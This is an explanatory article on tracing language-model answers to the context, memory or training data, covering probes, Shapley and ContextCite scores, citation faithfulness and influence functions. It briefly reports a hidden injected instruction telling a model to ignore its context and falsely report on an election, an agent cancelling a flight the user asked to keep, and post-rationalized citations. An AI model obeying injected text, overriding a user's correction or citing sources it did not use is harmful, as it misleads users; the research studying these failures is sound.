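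A passage can interfere with recall even if it is unrelated to the question. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) gives the example of a model that can name the director of *The Dark Knight* but fails when a passage about medieval poetry precedes the question. It cites a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues, in which six models did not give the answer they had learnt in more than 60% of such cases.

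### Errors despite a correct document

The opposite failure also occurs, in which a model has a correct and relevant document but contradicts it or adds claims that it does not support. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, use "hallucination" in this sense. They studied Llama-2-7B-chat on a set of responses that people had checked against the documents, and measured the use of each source:

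- For the document, they took the tokens that an attention head attended to most and measured how similar the model's final states at those tokens were to its state at the token it was writing.
- For the weights, they measured how much each MLP changed the probabilities of possible next tokens.

In 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads, the document score was higher for truthful responses than for hallucinated ones. The later MLPs changed the probabilities more in hallucinated responses than in truthful ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that the heads usually attend to the right information, but the model loses it on the way to the output while the later MLPs add too much information from the weights.

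To test this, they disturbed the attention of the copying heads and amplified the later MLPs while the model processed truthful responses. Both changes lowered the probability of the truthful text more than the same changes to other components did. This shows that such disturbances can spoil a correct answer, but not that the original errors arose this way. Strengthening the copying heads and weakening the MLPs did make Llama models more truthful. Another limitation is that the score for the weights counts any change an MLP makes, whether or not it involves a stored fact.

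In the museum example, the leaflet might give the closing time as four o'clock, and the model might still answer "5 p.m." because museums usually close then. That answer is fabricated even though the context describes the museum and states its closing time.

### Training a probe to identify the source

If copying and recall leave different patterns inside the model, a simple program might be able to tell them apart. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained such a program, called a probe, for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. To train it, they needed answers whose source they already knew, so they built examples in which only one source was available:

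1. They took a passage from Wikipedia and picked a name in it, such as a person or a town.
2. They tested in three ways whether the model could supply the name without the passage. One success was enough for the name to count as known.
3. If the name was known, they deleted it from the passage, so the model had to recall it. If it was unknown, they left it in, so the model had to read it.
4. They added an unfinished sentence that called for the name, and recorded the model's internal states as it answered.

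The probe takes a weighted average of the states at all layers and converts it into a probability. If hₗ is the state at layer l, αₗ is the weight the probe learns for that layer, and w and b are also learnt, then:

h = Σₗ αₗ hₗ

p(memory) = σ(w · h + b)

Here σ converts any number into a probability. The probe scored between 0.91 and 0.92 on new examples, where 1 is perfect, using the state at the first token of the answer. A program given only the passages scored about 0.65 to 0.67, so their wording contained some, but not most, of the information about the source. Without further training, the probe also identified the source in 92% to more than 99% of cases on two other sets of questions.

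The training examples have a built-in ambiguity, however. Whenever the model had to read the name, the name was also present in the passage and unknown to the model. The probe might therefore have learnt to detect whether the answer is in the text, or whether the model knows it, instead of which source the model used. Brink and colleagues ran three checks:

| What the model had | Result |
|---|---|
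| A fact it knew and an irrelevant passage | The probe attributed 92% of answers to memory |
| A fact it knew and a passage that also stated it | The probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the context |
| A fact it knew and an unrelated passage containing the answer's exact words | The probe's score fell to 0.724 |

The 92% shows that the probe does not simply respond to the presence of a document, and the 87.1% shows that it does not simply detect whether the model knows the fact. The 92% is compatible with the figure of over 60% from Cheng and colleagues, who counted how often a passage made models give up a learnt answer, because Brink and colleagues counted which source the probe predicted.

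Brink and colleagues take the 87.1% to mean that models overwhelmingly use the context when either the context or memory could supply the answer. But nobody knows the true source in these cases, so the probe's output can't be checked. A probe that partly detected whether the passage supports the answer would give the same result. The drop to 0.724 suggests that the mere presence of the right words influences the probe, although it still did better than chance.

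The researchers also compared the source the probe identified with the only source that could have supplied the right answer. When a model knew the fact but drew on an irrelevant passage, its error rate was up to about 70% higher than when it used memory. When only the passage contained the answer but the model drew on memory, its error rate was about 30% higher. These increases are relative, so an error rate of 20% would rise to 34% in the first case and 26% in the second.

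The smaller figure is puzzling, because a model that relies on memory for a fact it never learnt should nearly always be wrong. Either errors were already common among the answers read from the passage, or the probe labelled some answers incorrectly. Many answers were also wrong even though the probe indicated that the model had used the appropriate source, so using the right source does not guarantee a correct answer.

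### Documents that the model has seen before

If a document was in a model's training data, the model could reproduce its content without reading the supplied copy. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that an answer can therefore match the document in every detail and still come from memory, and that comparing the answer with the document will not reveal this.

They looked for a difference inside the model by running it twice, with and without the document. If hₗ(with) and hₗ(without) are the states at the last token in layer l, and vₗ is a chosen direction, they calculated:

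shiftₗ = (hₗ(with) − hₗ(without)) · vₗ

The number measures how far the document shifts the model's state along the direction in which such shifts varied most across a set of examples. A classifier then used the shifts from several layers to predict whether the document had been in the training data.

The experiment used 250 short Wikipedia passages per model. Half dated from before March 2017 and were probably in the training data, and half dated from after February 2018 and served as unseen text. Across nine models, the classifier achieved an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.95, while methods based only on the probability the model assigned to the text scored 0.55 to 0.60. The classifier's results hardly changed when the researchers limited it to the internal states. Adding noise to early layers in one Qwen model reduced the AUROC by about 0.4, but adding noise to the late layers that seemed most informative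 in Llama reduced it by only 0.02.

The dates are a possible weakness, because older and newer passages may differ in ways unrelated to training. Matching the passages by topic left most of the signal intact, but it would not remove every such difference. On another dataset, MIMIR, the classifier did no better than chance. Yu and colleagues blame a confound between whether a text was in the training data and where it came from. But such a confound would normally make two groups easier to separate, so it does not easily explain the failure.

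Yu and colleagues state that the classifier detects exposure during training and cannot certify which source the model used for any one answer. This limit would remain even if the classifier worked perfectly, because a model may have seen a document in training and still read the supplied copy. The study shows that familiar and unfamiliar documents can affect a model differently, but it does not identify any answer that looked document-based and actually came from memory.

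### Asking the model where its answer came from

A more direct approach is to ask the model. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied what determines its reply. They told four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to use a relevant document even if it contradicted what they knew, and to answer from knowledge otherwise. After each answer, they asked whether it had come from the document or from the model's own knowledge. For the question "What is the capital of France?", typical results were:

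| Document | Answer | Source that the model named |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is Paris." | Paris | Document |
| "The capital of France is Tokyo." | Tokyo | Document |
| "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | Paris | Own knowledge |
| "Snow melted slowly on the hills." | Paris | Own knowledge |

The model attributes "Paris" to different sources depending on the document. The researchers considered three explanations. The model might reread the document to check whether it contains the answer, compare its answer with the facts it has learned, or rely on a trace left in its internal state while it was answering.

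To separate these, the researchers edited the model's key-value cache between the answer and the question about its source. For each token and layer, this cache stores the key vector and a value vector, which holds the content that attention heads copy. The cached vectors for a word depend on everything before it, so the words "capital of France" have different vectors after a sentence about Paris than after one about snow. The researchers could therefore change what the model had stored without changing the words.

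The researchers first removed the document from the cache or replaced it with another. A model that had read "Tokyo" and answered "Tokyo" still named the document as its source every time, although it should have stopped doing so if it was checking the document again. In the reverse test, the researchers inserted a document stating the answer after a model had answered "Paris" from memory, and the model still named its own knowledge as the source. These edits changed no replies in any of the four models, even though the models could quote the replacement documents.

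Next, the researchers paired runs with the same question and answer but different documents. They copied the cached vectors for the question and answer from one run into the other, leaving the second run's document in place. The reply then matched that of the run the vectors came from in 100% of cases, in all four models and in both directions. Copying vectors from a run with the same kind of document did not change the reply. The answer and the knowledge in the weights were the same before and after copying, so comparing the two cannot by itself determine the reply.

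The results therefore favour the trace. It seems to be spread over the question and the answer, because copying the question's vectors alone changed as few as 7% of replies in one setting. In the two smaller models, the researchers also computed the average difference between value vectors from runs with supporting documents and runs with irrelevant ones. Adding or subtracting three times this average reversed 98.9% to 100% of the replies, while random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1%.

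These percentages measure what controls the reply, not how often it is correct. Afendulev and colleagues kept only runs with the expected answer and the expected named source, which was more than 90% of runs in most conditions. The expected source is clearly right for "Tokyo", which the model would not have recalled, but it is an assumption for "Paris" after a supporting document, because the model could have ignored the document and recalled the answer.

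The trace might record that a relevant document was available, that the model used it, or both. A further experiment suggests a connection with use. The researchers gave the models false documents, told them which source to prefer, and applied the same change while they were answering to push them towards the other source. Pushing towards memory switched 71% of OLMo's answers and 51% of Qwen's, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". Pushing towards the document switched 85% and 73%. So the trace is related to something that helps select the source, but Afendulev and colleagues do not claim to have separated use from availability.

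### What would show that a source was used

When the context describes what a question asks about, the model can read the answer there, but it may also have learnt the answer in training. For example, a model that has learnt that the Fenwick Museum closes at 5 p.m. on Sundays, and also has a leaflet that lists this time, could answer "5 p.m." from either source. To show that the model read the answer from the leaflet, a researcher has to intervene on the route from the leaflet's text to the answer.

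One test is to change the time in the leaflet to 4 p.m. and ask again. If the answer changes to match, the model follows the leaflet when it conflicts with the model's memory. The model may still work differently when the two agree, since Li and colleagues found that the effect of an attention head can reverse from one kind of text to another. Another test is to remove the leaflet. If the model still answers "5 p.m.", its memory was enough to produce the answer, but the leaflet may have been enough too. Philosophers use the term overdetermination for cases where two causes are each enough for an effect, so removing either one changes nothing.

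A better test blocks each route separately and then both together. The experimenter blocks reading by stopping the later positions from attending to the leaflet, and blocks recall by replacing the museum's name everywhere with an unfamiliar one, which leaves the leaflet readable. An unusual closing time, such as 4:40 p.m., would work better than five o'clock because the model would be unlikely to guess it when both routes are blocked. Measuring the probability of the closing time would also be better than looking only at the reply, since an unfamiliar name can make a chat model refuse to answer.

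| Blocking reading | Blocking recall | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | Answer stays | The model depended on the leaflet |
| Answer stays | Answer changes | The model depended on memory |
| Answer changes | Answer changes | The model needed both |
| Answer stays | Answer stays, but changes if both are blocked | Either source was enough |

In the last case, both routes may have contributed to the original answer, or one may have taken over only when the experimenter blocked the other. Hochman and colleagues found backup layers of this second kind for recall. Deciding between the two possibilities would require measuring which information reached the answer's position in the original run. A probe could help if its training examples distinguished information the model used from information that was merely available, for instance by including relevant documents that demonstrably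 did not affect the model's answer. Yu and colleagues likewise call for experiments that force a model to use one source, and for interventions on the layers that seem to carry the signal.

The answer in this example is grounded whether the model read it from the leaflet or recalled it from memory, because both support it. The source matters once the museum changes its hours and prints a new leaflet, because a model that had been relying on memory may keep answering "5 p.m."

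## Scoring which parts of the context caused an answer

Removing the leaflet is a simple test when the leaflet is the only document in the context. But a search program may add dozens of pages, and a user who doubts an answer wants to know which of them produced it. Context attribution extends the removal test to these cases. It divides the context into sources, which can be documents, sentences or single words, and scores how much each one contributed to the answer.

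Most methods delete some of the sources, run the model again and measure how probable the original answer still is. If a model misreads a museum leaflet and gives the closing time as "6 p.m.", the scores measure how much each source contributed to that answer. The calculation doesn't use the real closing time, so the same method applies to true and false answers.

### Three ways to calculate the scores

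The simplest method is leave-one-out. It compares the probability of the answer given the full context with its probability after one source is gone:

scoreᵢ = ln p(answer | full context) − ln p(answer | context without source i)

A score of zero means deleting the source made no difference, and a negative score means the source made the answer less likely. The method needs one extra run of the model for each source.

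Leave-one-out fails when two sources contain the same fact and so overdetermine the answer. Suppose a model has learnt nothing about the Fenwick Museum, and the context contains two copies of a leaflet that lists an unusual closing time, 4:40 p.m. In this invented example, the model gives "4:40 p.m." a probability of 0.95 with both copies, 0.95 with either one alone and 0.01 with neither. Each copy gets a score of ln 0.95 − ln 0.95 = 0, although the model could only have got the answer from them.

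Shapley values solve this problem. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of joint work among the people who did it. For context attribution, one imagines adding the sources in every possible order, notes how much each source raises the log-probability of the answer when it arrives, and takes the average. If v(S) is the log-probability of the answer given only the sources in the set S, and there are k sources in all, the value of source i is:

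φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that does not include i. In the example, whichever copy is added first raises the log-probability by ln 0.95 − ln 0.01 = 4.55, and the second adds nothing. Each copy comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 2.28. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same contrast in teams of AI agents. When every agent has a duplicate, leave-one-out gives none of them credit, whereas a reasonable method would give duplicates equal shares.

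*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) defines a retrieved document's contribution as its Shapley value. Calculating this exactly requires running the model on every subset of the documents, so it is practical only when there are few of them. Six documents have 64 subsets, and twenty have more than a million.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, get by with far fewer runs. They approximate the model's behaviour with a weighted sum in five steps:

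1. They split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. They draw a number of random deletion patterns, each of which keeps any given source with a probability of one half.
3. For each pattern j, they run the model and record the probability pⱼ of the original answer.
4. They convert this probability to log-odds, yⱼ = ln(pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ)), which can take any value.
5. They find the weights w and the constant b that minimise the following sum, and use the weights as scores:

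Σⱼ (yⱼ − b − Σᵢ wᵢmᵢⱼ)² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

Here mᵢⱼ is 1 if pattern j keeps source i and 0 if pattern j deletes it. The first part of the sum measures how badly the weights predict the model's behaviour. The second part is a penalty of strength λ that sets the weights of unimportant sources to exactly zero. This suits the task because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. For a question about the weather in Antarctica, 32 patterns were enough to score a context of 98 sentences.

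To test the scores, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. With 32 patterns, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and scores based on attention, gradients or similarity of meaning. It also found instructions that an attacker had hidden in the context, such as a sentence telling the model to ignore everything else and give a false report about an election. The hidden instruction got the highest score in more than 95% of cases, so the method can find the cause of an answer even when the answer is untrustworthy.

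A weighted sum assumes that the effects of the sources add up, which is untrue of the two leaflets. Fitting the weights to all four deletion patterns without the penalty gives each copy a weight of 3.77. Both copies therefore get credit, but the prediction is off by about 1.9 for every pattern, because the formula counts the second copy as adding as much as the first. Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn of this problem and suggest testing the weights on patterns not used in the fitting.

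Deleting text can also change the meaning of what remains. In one of their examples, the context states that John lives in Boston, that Charlie lives in New York, and that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" seems to mean John.

In *Attributing Response to Context*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the Jensen-Shannon divergence to find the important sentences, without fitting a weighted sum. Cheang and colleagues used the same divergence to measure how much an answer depends on its subject.

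### Two reasons for a score near zero

The three methods share a weakness that shows up even with a single leaflet. The probabilities in this table are invented:

| What the leaflet contains | Answer | Probability with the leaflet | Probability without it | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A closing time the model had not learnt | 4:40 p.m. | 0.95 | 0.01 | 4.55 |
| A closing time the model had already learnt | 4:40 p.m. | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
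| Only the café menu, so the model makes up a time | 5 p.m. | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

With only one source, the Shapley value equals the leave-one-out score. Before the penalty, ContextCite's weights would be about 7.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The penalty would pull the last two towards zero.

The second answer is grounded and the third is fabricated, but they have the same score. In both cases, the score correctly shows that the model did not need the leaflet to give its answer, but not what the model relied on instead. The probabilities themselves are not a dependable guide either, since a model can be as confident in an associated hallucination as in a correct answer.

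Shapley values worked for the two copies of the leaflet because an experimenter can delete both. When one copy of the fact is in the weights, it is present in every run, even when the context is empty. To divide the credit between the leaflet and the weights, the experimenter would need runs in which the model lacked the fact.

Blocking recall with an unfamiliar museum name, as in the earlier test of reading and recall, would come close to this. Suppose in the second case the model, given the new name, assigns "4:40 p.m." a probability of 0.95 with the leaflet and 0.01 without it. If we treat the leaflet and the learnt fact as two sources, their Shapley values are about 2.29 and 2.28. In the third case, the new name should change almost nothing, so both values should stay near zero.

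This would separate the two cases, but it is not a general test for fabricated answers. If the model had answered "6 p.m." because it had learnt the museum's weekday hours, the new name would change that answer too, and the false answer would be attributed to the weights.

### What contributed and what corroborates

A low score can also mislead because people expect it to measure support. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers use "attribution" for two different relations between a source and an answer.

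A source corroborates an answer if its content supports the answer. The answer might repeat the source's words, paraphrase them, or follow from them. Checking this requires only the source and the answer, so the result would be the same if another model had given that answer.

A source contributes to an answer if the answer would have been different without it. Worledge and colleagues define contribution mainly for training examples, by comparison with a model trained without the example. They add that for a source in the context, one can compare the answer with what the model would have answered without that source. The difference can be in probability or in meaning. Suppose a model answers that the Moon's diameter is 3,475 kilometres. A source contributed to the meaning of this answer if, without it, the model would have answered "at least 3,000 kilometres", but not if it would have answered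 "3,475,000 metres".

The two relations can occur separately:

| | The leaflet supports the answer | The leaflet does not support the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The leaflet contributed** | The model reads the Sunday closing time | The model mistakes the weekday closing time for the Sunday one |
| **The leaflet did not contribute** | The model already knew the time and would have given it anyway | The leaflet contains only a menu, and the model makes up a time |

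Leave-one-out, Shapley values over deletions and ContextCite measure contribution. Checking corroboration as well would separate the last two cases in the example with invented probabilities, but it would not always show whether the model recalled the answer or guessed it. If a leaflet lists 5 p.m. and gets a low contribution score, the model may have learnt the museum's hours, or it may have guessed a common closing time that happened to match. The same doubt remains if the leaflet contains only a menu, since the model may have recalled the time correctly or made it up.

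Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B only the context sentences with the highest contribution scores and asked whether its own answer followed from them. Its replies predicted the accuracy of its answers better than its replies when given the whole context. If the sentences that produced an answer do not support it, the model has probably misread something.

Some methods calculate contribution scores that measure something closer to corroboration. *MaxShapley* (2025) calculates Shapley values for sources found by a search program, to credit their providers. It is fast because it uses only the question, the sources and the finished response, and never runs the model with sources missing. Two models that gave the same response would therefore produce the same scores, even if only one had used the sources.

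The distinction also matters for the citations that models write. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and causally influenced it. Suppose a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that states this. The model could produce the same text by taking the answer from the document, or by generating it from what it learned in training and then citing a document that agrees. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalization, and estimated that it accounted for up to 57% of citations.

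Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a better control. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct five passages and told it to end each sentence with one citation. They then copied four words from one of its sentences into a passage it had not cited for that sentence, and asked again. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon.

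The citation moved to the edited passage in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia passages, and in 2.9% of cases on a fourth set based on web pages. Without the added words, the model cited these passages for the sentence in question only in a few answers that repeated a sentence.

The control matters more in another version of the test, which added the words to a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The model cited these passages somewhere in its answer in 100% of cases before the edit and in 79% to 90% of cases after it. Without the first figure, the second would look like widespread post-rationalization. Khan and Bhuyan note that Wallat and colleagues did not subtract such a baseline.

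Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the edited passage may be a clumsy way of following instructions, since the passage does contain some of the sentence's words. Their experiment also measures only what determines the citation. When the citation moves to the cartoon, this shows that the citation is poor evidence of where the name came from, but not whether the model read "Heath Ledger" in the article or recalled it.

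Khan and Bhuyan tested three search models that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model with rewards for correct answers. None was measurably better at citing, and one was 3 percentage points worse on the web pages.

### Scores after a model has learnt the passages

The leaflet example implies that a source's score will fall once a model learns its content. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested this in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* by fine-tuning LLaMA3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on a collection of cybersecurity texts. Without any passages in the context, accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 42.2% to 76.6% for LLaMA3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B, so these two models had learnt much of the material.

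The test had 1,987 questions, each with six passages. Three came from the collection used for fine-tuning and three from a collection that the fine-tuning had left out. Trinh and colleagues compared four methods:

- ContextCite.
- AttriBoT, a faster approximation of leave-one-out.
- TracLLM, which repeatedly halves the context and scores each part both by deleting it and by giving it to the model alone.
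- TokenShapley, which deletes nothing and instead compares the model's internal states for the answer with those for the context.

Even before fine-tuning, more than one passage often supported the answer. On Qwen3-32B, ContextCite's highest-scoring passage alone recovered 57% of the accuracy that the full context added, but deleting it removed only 7%. TracLLM's top three passages recovered all of the added accuracy, and deleting them removed 44%. The remaining passages could evidently supply much of the same information.

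To measure consistency, Trinh and colleagues had each method rank the six passages for the original model and again for the fine-tuned one. They compared the two rankings by rank-biased overlap:

consistency = (1 − ρ) Σ_d ρ^(d−1) × (share of passages common to both top-d lists)

They set ρ to 0.5, which gives the top ranks most of the weight. Identical rankings score about 1. The scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, depending on the model and the method. Two random rankings of six passages would average a little over 0.3 by this formula, so the lowest scores are close to chance.

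The second measure, source separation, tests whether the scores show which collection a passage came from. Trinh and colleagues kept only the questions that the fine-tuned model, but not the original model, answered correctly without any passages. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, they then labeled a passage "in-context" evidence if it received more than an equal share of the total positive score, and "in-weight" knowledge otherwise. For the other two methods, the labels also depended on how well the model could produce the answer without any context.

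Half of the passages came from each collection, so random labels would have an accuracy of 0.5. The best result was 0.52, for TokenShapley on LLaMA3-8B, and all the others were also close to 0.5. Moving the threshold between the two labels did not help.

This failure shows that the scores cannot identify passages whose content a model has learnt. It is weaker evidence that the methods measure contribution badly, because the correct labels record where a passage came from rather than whether the model used it. The fine-tuned model could answer the chosen questions without any of the six passages, so even a perfect measure of contribution might score all six near zero and fail to sort them.

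### Whether the scores ought to stay the same

Trinh and colleagues interpret low consistency as a fault in the methods. They assume that a passage which contributes to an answer still contributes when the model also has the same knowledge in its weights, so a faithful score should not change.

A counterfactual account of causation implies the opposite. On this account, one thing causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Deleting the leaflet changes the answer before the model learns the museum's hours, but has almost no effect afterwards. The causal relation between the leaflet and the answer has changed, so an accurate score should fall, as it does from 4.55 to 0.02 in the example. Trinh and colleagues found that, after fine-tuning, scores from the three methods that delete text shifted downwards, while those from TokenShapley changed only slightly.

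Their assumption has some merit, because overdetermination is a well-known problem for the simple counterfactual account. Suppose two guards each tell a visitor that the museum closes at 4:40. Either guard alone would have been enough for the visitor to believe this, so on the simple account neither guard caused the belief. To avoid this result, one can ask whether the belief would depend on the first guard if the second had been silent. By this standard, the leaflet could still be a cause after fine-tuning, because the answer would depend on it if the model had not learnt the hours.

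But this standard is too broad. It would count the leaflet as a cause even if the model had recalled the answer without using it, because the model would have used the leaflet if it could not recall the answer. One would also have to show that information from the leaflet reached the answer in the original run. Fine-tuning may change this, for example if a model uses the passage less after learning a fact. The score should stay the same only if the model still uses the passage as much as before, and the experiment did not test this.

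The assumption fits corroboration better. A passage that supports an answer supports it just as well after the model has learnt its content. Trinh and colleagues also define a good score partly by whether a passage helps the model answer *correctly*. A method that met this standard could not explain an error, because it would give no credit to the passage that misled the model.

Low consistency also has other possible causes. Fine-tuning changes a model in many ways besides adding particular facts. If the two models gave different answers to a question, the rankings could differ simply because they explain different answers. ContextCite's random deletions also add variation, so it would help to know how closely two runs on the same model agree.

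A user who discards low-scoring passages can still lose evidence needed to check the answer. In one of Trinh and colleagues' examples, a passage of documentation correctly states that a command works in an older version of the programming library pandas. The passage may get a low score because the model already learned this in training. Finding out which source a model used requires other methods, such as the probes that Brink and colleagues trained on internal states.

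### Finding what misled the model

Contribution and corroboration differ most when an answer is wrong, because the text that led to the error and the text that would correct it can be in different places. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) studies this in long conversations between users and models that can look up records and make bookings.

In such conversations, a statement often depends on an earlier message that the model itself wrote, and a single round of scoring tends to stop at that message. For example, one model told a customer that travel insurance would provide a full refund. Ordinary attribution gave the highest score to a message confirming the cancellation, which did not mention insurance. The statement was based on the customer's health problem and an entry in the booking record, both much earlier in the conversation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a smaller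 example. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the age may not be attributed to anything in the context, because the model worked it out from its own previous sentence.

Tokengeist repeats the scoring to trace such chains backwards:

1. It scores all earlier messages for their effect on the chosen statement and selects up to three with the highest scores.
2. If the model wrote one of these messages, it scores the messages before that one in the same way.
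3. If the message is the result of a lookup, it continues from the request that produced the result.
4. It stops at messages from the user or the system, and finally removes links that are much weaker than the strongest one at the same point.

Tang and colleagues tested this on 3,970 statements from 685 conversations, after holding some out to choose the settings. In the airline and retail conversations, repeating the scoring raised the average share of original sources found from 18% to 87% with the two best attention-based scores, which measure how much a model attends to each message and involve no deletion. On the other set of conversations, using ContextCite's deletion scores at each step recovered the links almost as well.

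Some of the statements were hallucinations, which Tang and colleagues define as statements that are wrong or unsupported given the conversation. In one case, a user asked a model to cancel a flight and a hotel booking, then added that the flight should stay. The model cancelled the flight anyway and reported that it had done so. The first request caused the error, and the correction shows that the model should have kept the flight.

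The researchers checked how well each method found both kinds of message. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the right messages and few wrong ones:

| Method | What misled the model | Evidence for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, one round | 0.155 | 0.296 |
| AT2 (weighted attention), one round | 0.178 | 0.286 |
| AttnTrace (attention on random samples of the context), one round | 0.249 | 0.207 |
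| Tokengeist with attention | 0.657 | 0.281 |
| Tokengeist with AT2 | 0.664 | 0.263 |
| Tokengeist with AttnTrace | 0.636 | 0.280 |

Tracing the chain backwards made the methods far better at finding what had misled the model, but mostly no better at finding the evidence for the right answer. A measure of contribution should behave this way. If the model ignored the user's correction, the correction did not produce the false report, so a good explanation of the report should leave it out.

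The contrast partly reflects how Tang and colleagues defined the sources. Language models produced most of the reference labels, under instructions not to count corrective evidence as the source of a false statement. If a model made an error because it misunderstood a correction, the labels would still exclude that correction.

Tang and colleagues also replaced 19 false statements with correct ones and left the rest of each conversation unchanged. For example, they changed an appointment's end time from "02:00 PM" to "02:00 AM", the time in an earlier record. Attention scores then found the direct evidence with an F1 of 0.903, with or without repeated rounds. The same method therefore identifies different messages depending on whether the statement is true or false. However, because the researchers wrote the correct statements, this result only shows which messages the attention scores link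 to a statement when a model reads the conversation. It doesn't show what caused a model to write the statement.

The same doubt applies to many of the main results, because the scoring model had usually not written the conversation. Tang and colleagues therefore had two models rewrite the model's side of some conversations and then score their own statements. Tokengeist again did better than a single round of scoring.

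Some false statements have no source in the conversation. Tang and colleagues call these unsupported inventions and assign them no earlier message as a source. Tokengeist removes weak links by comparing each link with the strongest one, so it always keeps the strongest, however weak, and links even an unsupported invention to at least one message. A deletion score near zero would be a better sign that nothing in the conversation prompted the statement, although a fact the model learnt in training could get the same score.

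## Tracing an answer to training data and to the training objective

If nothing in the context prompted an answer, its causes lie in the weights, and therefore in training. Training-data attribution scores how much each training example contributed to an answer. The most direct method would be to delete one document from the training data, train the model again and ask the same question. If deleting the Fenwick Museum's web page lowered the probability of "5 p.m.", the page contributed to that answer. Training a large model even once is expensive, so nobody can retrain it for each of billions of documents. Influence functions estimate the effect of deleting a document without retraining.

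### How influence functions work

During pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, a program adjusts the weights θ to minimise the average loss. The loss L(x, θ) of a document x is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its text. Suppose that one document x counts for slightly more than the others, by an amount ε. The best weights are then:

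θ*(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σᵢ L(xᵢ, θ) + ε L(x, θ)

Here N is the number of documents, and setting ε to −1/N removes x altogether. The influence of x is the rate at which the log-probability of the answer changes as ε moves away from zero:

influence(x) = −∇ln p(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ*)

The symbol ∇ stands for a gradient, which lists how much a quantity changes when each weight increases slightly. A document gets a high score if the weight changes that make its text more probable also make the answer more probable. The matrix H, or Hessian, describes how the total loss curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse gives less importance to weight changes that would make the model much worse at predicting the rest of its training text.

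The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion weights. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, therefore used an approximation that treats the layers as independent and includes only the MLP weights. Even with this approximation, ranking all the pretraining documents for one question would take about as much computation as pretraining, so they scored a sample of 5 million. To check the method, they removed documents from a fine-tuning set according to their influence and retrained the model. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random.

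### Searching for the same words

Searching the training data for the words of the answer takes less computation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data. The tool uses a sorted index of all 4.6 trillion training tokens to find the longest match that starts at each point in a response. It keeps the phrases least likely to occur by chance and displays up to ten matching documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an average response. For example, when a model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool found the same phrase in training documents that the user could open and check.

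An influence function estimates how a model would change if a document counted for more in training, whereas a match shows only that the phrase was in the training data. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the response or as evidence for it. The institute's researchers told GeekWire that they had traced some false claims to documents containing wrong information, but one of them, Hanna Hajishirzi, added, "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause". They had also found the sum 36 + 59, with its answer, several times in their training data. Anthropic had traced Claude's answer for the same sum to calculations inside the model. Both findings could be right, since a model may calculate an answer that also appears in its training data.

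Exact matching misses a source that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with changed names. The tool did much worse than a rival method on passages longer than 15 tokens, because every new name interrupts the match. Exact matching can also find pages that don't support the answer. If a model makes up the Fenwick Museum's hours, the words "closes at 5 p.m. on Sundays" may still match the pages of other museums.

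### Whether the influential texts state the fact

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched all 365 million passages on which they had trained an 8-billion-parameter model. Their method, TrackStar, compares the gradients of a passage and an answer after correcting them and scaling them to the same length. They tested it against BM25, which matches words, and Gecko, which matches meanings.

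They first checked whether the highest-ranked passages state or imply the fact. A method scores 1 for a question if its top passage does, ½ if the first passage that does is ranked second, and so on. To check whether the passages affect the model, they then trained the finished model for one more step on a passage and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer.

| Method | Score for finding passages that support the fact | Average change in the answer's probability |
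|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | +2.11% |

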